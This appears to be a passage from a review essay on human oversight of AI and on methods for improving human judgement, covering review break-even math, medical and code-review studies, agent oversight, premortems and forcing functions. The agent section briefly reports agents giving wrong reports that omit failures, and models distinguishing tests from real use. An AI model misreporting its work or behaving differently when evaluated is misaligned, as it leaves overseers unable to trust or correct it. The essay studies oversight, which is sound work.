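Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that to succeed, a reviewer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. On this view, the failures that Green collected show that reviewers often lack at least one of these, not that review can never work. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests that organisations may have to test whether their oversight is effective, perhaps by comparing several designs.

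These replies concede much of Green's case, since he also wanted evidence that review works before anyone relied on it. They answer the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not the complaint that governments require oversight without checking that it works.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *p* of cases. Reviewers catch a share *h* of its errors and wrongly reject a share *f* of its correct answers. After review, the share of cases with errors is

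*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the correct answers that they spoil. The total is lower than *p* only if

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *h*).

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *h* was 0.202 and *f* was 0.073, so the break-even error rate is 0.073/0.275, or about 27%. Reviewers like these would improve a system with a higher error rate and worsen one with a lower error rate. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 cases.

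| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,000 | 808 | 438 | 3,630 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 202 | 657 | 1,455 |
| 2% | 200 | 40 | 715 | 875 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. In practice, a doctor might reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, so this assumption makes review look more effective than it is. The calculation also assumes that every wrong rejection adds an error, which overstates the harm when a rejection only sends the case to a colleague for a second opinion.

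The rejection rates are the weakest part of the evidence because they come from laypeople solving puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Professionals reviewing cases in their own field could do much better, though they could also be worse at catching errors if they rarely saw one.

Finally, the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If missing an error is *k* times as bad as making a correct answer wrong, the break-even point becomes *f* / (*f* + *kh*). For an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, these reviewers would do more good than harm only if *k* were at least 18. A ratio that high is plausible for a missed cancer versus an unnecessary scan, but harder to defend for a wrongly granted loan versus a wrongly refused one.

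Even a reviewer who catches every AI error can make the results worse by rejecting correct answers. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, this happens when the reviewer rejects more than about 2% of the correct answers. For a reviewer who catches only half the errors, the limit is about 1%. These limits fall as the AI becomes more accurate, so the reviewer's value depends more on leaving correct answers alone.

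Green found almost the opposite view in some official guidance, which warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as fully automated. But a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 98% of the time would agree with it 98% of the time, so the agreement rate can't distinguish that reviewer from one who approves nearly everything without looking.

### Experiments on people and AI together

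In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can be effective. People can take over when the AI fails, catch its individual errors, or achieve "synergy", in which the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

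Combining people with an AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is what the break-even calculation predicts. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no clear difference.

These experiments are mostly out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because the systems in them are several years old. The pattern in the results is more worrying than the average, because AI now outperforms people on many more tasks.

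Newer experiments show that a combination of people and AI can also do worse than people alone. This happened on Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, which the researchers chose because their AI nearly always got them wrong.

If a hospital is not allowed to use an AI without a doctor, its choice is between doctors with AI and doctors without it. The pooled experiments support using doctors with AI. They suggest leaving the person out only where the AI could work alone.

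### Mammography

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that people and AI can work well together. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, or AI-supported screening.

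In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score. Most scans were then read by one radiologist each, and those with the highest scores by two. The software also marked suspicious areas, but a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
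| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

There was no increase in false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Some of those may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. A clear fall in them would be stronger evidence that screening was missing fewer dangerous cancers. The trial shows that the new procedure finds more cancer with less work, but it has not yet shown that the procedure saves lives.

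The radiologists examined the scans themselves rather than approving an AI's diagnoses, and the AI mainly determined which scans needed a second reader. It could make the radiologists more efficient without requiring them to recognise its errors. The marks may still have influenced them, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the risk scores.

Screening also shows that some errors have to count for more than others, because missing a cancer is far worse than giving a healthy woman another examination. About 8 women in every 1,000 had cancer, so a rule that declared everyone healthy would make about 8 errors. The radiologists with AI made about 17, missing one or two of the cancers and calling back about 15 healthy women. A simple count of errors would therefore favour the rule, which nobody recommends because it would miss every cancer.

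### Whether reviewers can become skilled

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition were reliable cues and long practice with good feedback. A person who reviews AI answers may have neither. An AI's errors can be as fluent and detailed as its correct answers, so the text itself may offer few cues for telling them apart. A reviewer who knows the subject can use other cues, as the staff in Allegheny County did, but only with information besides the AI's output.

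Reviewers also get little practice at catching errors, because good systems rarely fail. Someone who reviews 50 answers a day from a system with a 2% error rate will be shown about one error a day. At the detection rate in Shaw and Nave's experiment, they would catch about one a week.

People are also worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same happens in review, *h* falls as the AI improves, and the calculation above overestimates how well reviewers of accurate systems perform.

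Reviewers tend to get more feedback on the answers they reject than on those they accept. A colleague may look again at a rejected answer, but usually nobody rechecks a wrong answer that was accepted, so the error may come to light months later or not at all. Radiologists in a screening programme get better feedback, because further tests show whether the patients they call back have cancer, and some of the cancers they miss turn up later.

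### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, but they must still take over when something goes wrong, which is when they most need skill.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during an examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, counting how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

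Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 very experienced doctors. Allowing for chance, the true fall could have been from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

The study compared two periods with different patients and did not randomise doctors to use AI or work without it. Something else may have changed between the periods, such as the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths, a habit that might fade quickly without it.

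The result also doesn't show that AI harmed patients overall, because it excludes the examinations in which the doctors used AI. It matters most for a hospital that expects its doctors to notice what the AI misses, or to manage without the AI when it stops working.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software companies have some of the best records of what happens when AI produces more work than people can check. Before a change goes into a program, a second developer usually reviews it and can ask for corrections.

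*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of the changes. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The company later began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers concluded that the company had kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, who had not become any faster.

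The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. By one estimate, reversals per developer grew 1.4-fold while the number of changes grew 1.8-fold. This is evidence against the fear that hurried review would let through a lot of bad code. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, so the figure leaves out security holes and other problems that take longer to appear. It also doesn't measure how much the human reviewers contributed. Perhaps the AI's code was good enough to need less review, or many of the mistakes were caught by automatic tests, which don't exist for most decisions about loans or benefits.

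Public records show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of it, but this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much each person contributed. For people who ran fleets of AI agents, the review rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so the agents can't explain all of the difference.

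When people review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes received more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

Companies can use AI to review code as well as to write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed around a thousand developers and found no support for the idea that this solves the problem of the volume of code to be reviewed. Its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they have too much to check, so the survey doesn't show that the tools are useless.

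### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out many steps on its own, such as searching for information, editing files and sending messages. Someone who oversees it has to judge these steps as well as the final answer.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, which is above the break-even point of 27%, although the chance for each step is far below it. If a reviewer rejected individual steps as often as Shaw and Nave's participants rejected answers, most of the steps they stopped would be correct. Reviewing the finished task looks more worthwhile, but one mistake is harder to find in a long record, and by then the agent may have deleted a file or sent a payment.

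Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In terms of dual-process theory, they say that routine approvals encourage System 1 thinking and that people don't easily switch to System 2 mid-task.

De Neys's model could explain how this happens. Each harmless request would strengthen the intuition to approve, making the next request less likely to raise enough doubt to start deliberation. This is an inference, and the evidence on coding agents that Mitchell and colleagues cite is early and partly consists of developers' own accounts. The volume of requests could also explain much of the problem, because nobody can deliberate about hundreds a day and still get other work done.

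Experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee AI agents. Some rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work. But an agent's report is sometimes wrong or leaves out failures, so a person who reads only the report may approve work that failed or was never done.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train AI models partly on people's reactions to their output, so if people carelessly approve mistakes, later models could learn to repeat them.

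Testing agents before release can't fully replace oversight, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

### Other reasons to have a reviewer

Correcting errors is only one purpose of human review. Crootof and colleagues also list roles such as justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and making someone accountable. A reviewer who fails the break-even test may still be useful in another role.

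Appeals are the clearest example of how human review can correct AI errors. Someone who has been refused benefits can ask a person to reconsider and can supply facts that the AI never had. People are also more likely to appeal if the decision was wrong, so the error rate should be higher among appeals than among all decisions. Both factors make it easier for a reviewer to improve the outcome. But Green pointed out that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use the process.

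Deciding whether to stop an AI system requires different information from correcting a single output. A clerk who sees one case at a time may not notice that an AI's error rate has risen from 2% to 6%, but someone who checks a random sample each week probably would. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers monitor performance across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy. A third layer of oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

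A reviewer can be accountable without catching every error, since an official can answer for a decision and explain it even if a machine made most of it. But the official must have had enough time and information to decide differently. Otherwise the public blames the official, as it blamed the 737 Max pilots, while the people who designed and bought the system are not held accountable.

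## Methods that make people check their judgements

A reviewer with enough time and information may still accept the first plausible answer. To prevent this, some methods train or prompt the reviewer, while others change the procedure, for example by collecting several people's judgements before they can influence one another.

### Training better first answers

A short explanation can change the answer that comes to mind first. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, had people solve versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle before and after a few practice problems. After each practice problem, one group read a few sentences that gave the right answer and explained why the tempting one is wrong, while the other group got no explanation. As in the earlier two-response experiments, everyone answered each test problem twice, with eight seconds for the first answer.

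In the second study, the share of first answers that were correct rose from 8% to 54% in the trained group and from 5% to 11% in the untrained group. When people who had improved gave a correct final answer, their first answer had usually been correct too, so they had mostly stopped making the mistake rather than learned to catch it.

Two months later, 34 of the trained people took the test again. Their first answers were right 6% of the time before training, 58% just after it and 40% at the retest. The researchers didn't retest the untrained group, so some of the remaining improvement could have come from practice.

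The training was also narrow, improving answers to a variant with two balls but not to other trick puzzles. About a third of trained people still gave the wrong answer, though they were less sure of it than before. A few sentences of explanation are too little to teach algebra, so they probably worked by getting people to use what they already knew. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) extended the method to base-rate problems and problems like the Linda problem, and again found that training improved people's intuitions.

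*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on training people to avoid errors that occur in many kinds of work. Participants either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a detective game for about an hour. The game led players into biased decisions, showed them how biased they had been, and gave them practice problems. One experiment covered biases such as looking only for evidence that supports one's own view, and the other covered biases such as anchoring and judging by resemblance.

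| Fall in bias scores | Right after training | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

People who watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases straight afterwards, but people who played the game gave fewer biased answers. There was no untrained group, so part of each fall in biased answers may come from taking a similar test again.

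The usual objection to such training is that people forget it when nobody reminds them of bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this on 290 business students in Paris. The students played one of the games before or after an ordinary class in which they decided whether a racing team should enter a race on a cold day. Racing looked profitable, but anyone who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Nobody told the students that the game and the racing case were connected.

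Of the trained students, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of the untrained ones. Some copies of the abstract give the reduction as 29%, but it works out at 19%. The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result held up after the researchers adjusted for grades and several other factors. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a new kind of problem, although most of the trained students still made the worse choice.

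Longer teaching has had larger effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a semester-long university class. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, got students to commit to the rule, and then spent months giving them harder cases where they tended to forget it. One rule was to ignore money already spent that can't be recovered. Students rated how strong a reason such spending was to carry on, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The average rating in the class fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while students in other philosophy classes stayed at 5.5. Among the 94 students who answered new questions 16 months later, the average was 1.9 for those who had taken the class and 4.2 for the others.

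Students chose their own classes, only one question tested each rule, and all the tests had the same format. A semester of teaching is also expensive. Even so, the class is the best evidence that the effects of training can last more than a few months.

### Considering the opposite

People can also try to correct a judgement after making it. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Asking people to be fair and unbiased did not reduce their tendency to favour the study that agreed with them. They were less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

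Asking people for contrary reasons also reduces anchoring. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' average valuations differed by about 1,040 marks, but by only about 350 marks among experts who first had to say what might be wrong with the suggested price. The request for contrary reasons makes people look for information that the anchor had kept them from considering, whereas telling them to be unbiased gives them no specific step to take.

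Listing reasons a judgement might be wrong takes a minute or two, but it doesn't always work. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers were overconfident about reaching their goals in upcoming cases, and that asking some of them to list reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration. Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable. They struggled to think of ten, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. Two or three reasons are probably enough.

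### The premortem

A **premortem** applies the same idea to a group's plan. Gary Klein developed it, and Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the steps:

1. The team learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
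5. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein (2007) writes in *Performing a Project Premortem* that projects fail partly because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning. In a premortem, the task is to find faults, so a critic doesn't look disloyal. In one premortem, a team member who had kept quiet until then pointed out that the project's software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

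The evidence for premortems is thin given how popular they are. Klein cited a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But Collins points out that the participants produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers didn't assess how good those reasons were.

Later studies tested premortems more directly. In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming among 101 experienced managers and engineers working in small teams. A panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. This is the most encouraging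 result, but it comes from one 45-minute exercise based on a past project, not from teams planning their own work.

Lower confidence is useful only if it leads people to act differently. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four experiments with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Imagining failure, as people do in a premortem, made participants less confident. But they tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to take steps to improve their results than participants who hadn't imagined failing. Participants worked alone, so the experiments don't test whether a premortem helps a team's quiet members speak up.

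Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that a written list of reasons why a policy might fail can leak to the press, and that participants can use the exercise to delay or weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record.

### Slowing down in medicine

Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2014) found that trainee doctors told to be thorough and reflective diagnosed no more accurately than those told to work as fast as they could without making mistakes. The study tested the common advice that doctors should slow down because misdiagnosis comes from quick, intuitive thinking. The 204 trainees diagnosed written cases on a computer. The reflective group spent 89 seconds on each case, compared with 69 seconds for the fast group, and both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right.

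Teaching doctors about biases has had similar results. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught medical students to watch for errors such as ending the search after one finding, but the students later made those errors about as often as untrained students.

Checklists work better when they contain medical knowledge. In 2013, Taro Shimizu and colleagues gave some medical students a list of diseases that can cause the patient's symptom, and others a list of general reminders, such as to check for bias in their thinking. The list of diseases helped with difficult cases, but the reminders did not. Students can recognise a rare disease on a list even if they wouldn't have thought of it by reflecting.

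Sílvia Mamede and colleagues (2020) found that knowledge gave a similar advantage. They taught trainee doctors in Brazil the features that distinguish diseases that look alike. When a later case resembled a disease the trainees had recently come across, they were less likely than others to mistake it for that disease. They resisted the availability heuristic even though the lesson was about diseases rather than heuristics.

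These results fit those of Lawson and colleagues, whose participants gained less than 3 points when urged to reflect. Someone who doesn't know the relevant rule or disease gains little from being told to think harder, because they will usually spend longer reaching the same answer.

### Decision hygiene

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommended a set of habits they called **decision hygiene**. Washing your hands prevents infections without your knowing which germs you have removed, and in the same way these habits are meant to prevent errors that nobody has identified. There are three main ones:

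- People write down their own estimates before they discuss them.
- They rate each relevant factor separately, on its own evidence.
- They put off any overall verdict until all the ratings are in.

Independent estimates matter because people copy each other's errors. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students estimate quantities such as Switzerland's population density several times. When students could see each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate on average, and the students became more confident. Discussion can still help, since teams made better forecasts than individuals in the Good Judgment Project, but group members should record their own estimates first.

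Irrelevant information can influence experts as well. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. A laboratory can prevent this at almost no cost by having examiners record their judgement before they learn anything about the case.

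Separate ratings go back to Kahneman's work in the Israeli army. After learning that the assessments of officer candidates were nearly worthless, he designed a new interview for recruits. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, and scored each trait before going on to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. This intuitive overall score did just as well as the sum, which suggests that intuition can be useful if people have gathered the facts first.

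Research on hiring supports this kind of structure. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) pooled many studies and found that structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Researchers have tested the parts of this procedure much more than the whole, so it is unclear how much a company gains by adopting all of it. The benefit also lasts only as long as people follow the procedure, and many dislike it, as Kahneman's interviewers did.

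### Deciding before the machine answers

**Cognitive forcing functions** are design features that make people think before they can accept a machine's advice. In the standard test, from 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Across the three designs combined, people followed fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

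Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which none of the three forcing functions tested reduced the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Many AI systems now write a plan before they carry out a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find mistakes. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts by GPT-4o, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

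People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, which the abstract presents as a success, but they reliably outperformed only the group given what-if questions. None of the three groups did reliably better than people who answered no questions. Participants still thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an organisation can't choose a method by asking its reviewers which they like.

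Forcing functions may also lead people to reject more good advice. This drawback matters more with models newer than GPT-4o, which make fewer and less obvious mistakes. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record their own opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When an AI is accurate, rejecting even a few more of its correct answers can outweigh the benefit of catching its errors, as the break-even formula in the previous section shows.

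Deciding first is more valuable if the organisation uses both answers. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

- both are right on 76% of questions (0.80 × 0.95)
- only the AI is right on 19%
- only the doctor is right on 4%
- both are wrong on 1%.

The doctor and the AI disagree on 23% of the questions, and the AI is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A doctor who always kept her own answer would therefore do much worse than one who always accepted the AI's. But if a third person could settle every disagreement correctly, the error rate would fall from the AI's 5% to 1%. Real gains would be smaller, because arbiters make mistakes too, and people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. The doctor has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, since otherwise she might agree with many of its mistakes and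 nobody would review them.

### Planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, and then notifies the screener that the image was a test.

Planted errors also keep people alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had found that people miss many more targets when targets are rare. In 2007, they tried giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. People then kept searching carefully through longer periods with few targets and little feedback. If a reviewer reads 50 answers a day and one contains a real error, adding four answers with planted errors would raise the share with errors from 2% to about 9% and increase the reading by 8%.

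A reviewer's catch rate, the share of planted errors they find, is reliable only if many errors are planted. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. Software engineers in the 1970s used catch rates to estimate how many real errors remained in a program. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors (30/0.6), so they missed about 20.

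This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Gaube and colleagues note that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. Crude mistakes typed into a fluent answer would inflate the catch rate, so it is better to reuse mistakes the AI has actually made. The test should also include answers known to be correct, to expose reviewers who get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. The system must also remove any missed planted errors before they reach a patient or customer.

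### Better judges or better procedures

The right method depends on why people are making mistakes.

| Cause of the error | Most promising method | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know the relevant rule or facts | Teaching with practice, or a checklist that supplies the facts | Over a year for a long course; a checklist helps only while in use |
| They know the rule but don't apply it | A short explanation and practice on that kind of problem | Partly, for at least two months |
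| They have settled on one answer or plan | Considering the opposite, or a premortem | For that decision |
| They disagree with each other or with themselves | Independent estimates, averaging or a formula | While in use |
| They rarely see an error | Planted errors with feedback | While it continues |

Changing the procedure usually reduces inconsistency more than training does. Averaging two independent judgements halves squared noise, and training would have to cut each person's noise by about 30% to achieve the same reduction. The Good Judgment Project's training course, one of the more successful, reduced forecasters' squared error by about 8%.

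The second judgement should come from somebody else if possible. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) found that people who guessed twice and averaged their guesses gained only about a tenth as much accuracy as they would have from averaging in another person's guess. Those who waited three weeks before guessing again gained about a third as much.

Pooling can also make up for gaps in knowledge, because different people know different things. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2019) combined the diagnoses that doctors and medical students had independently given for the same online cases. Individuals included the right diagnosis among their top three 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for groups of nine. Norman's trainees gained nothing from an extra 20 seconds each, but getting nine opinions takes far more time than that, so a hospital would have to save this method for difficult cases.

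Averaging doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. If a hundred people all answer the bat-and-ball problem by saying that the ball costs 10 cents, their average is also 10 cents. A few sentences of explanation would help more than asking another hundred people.
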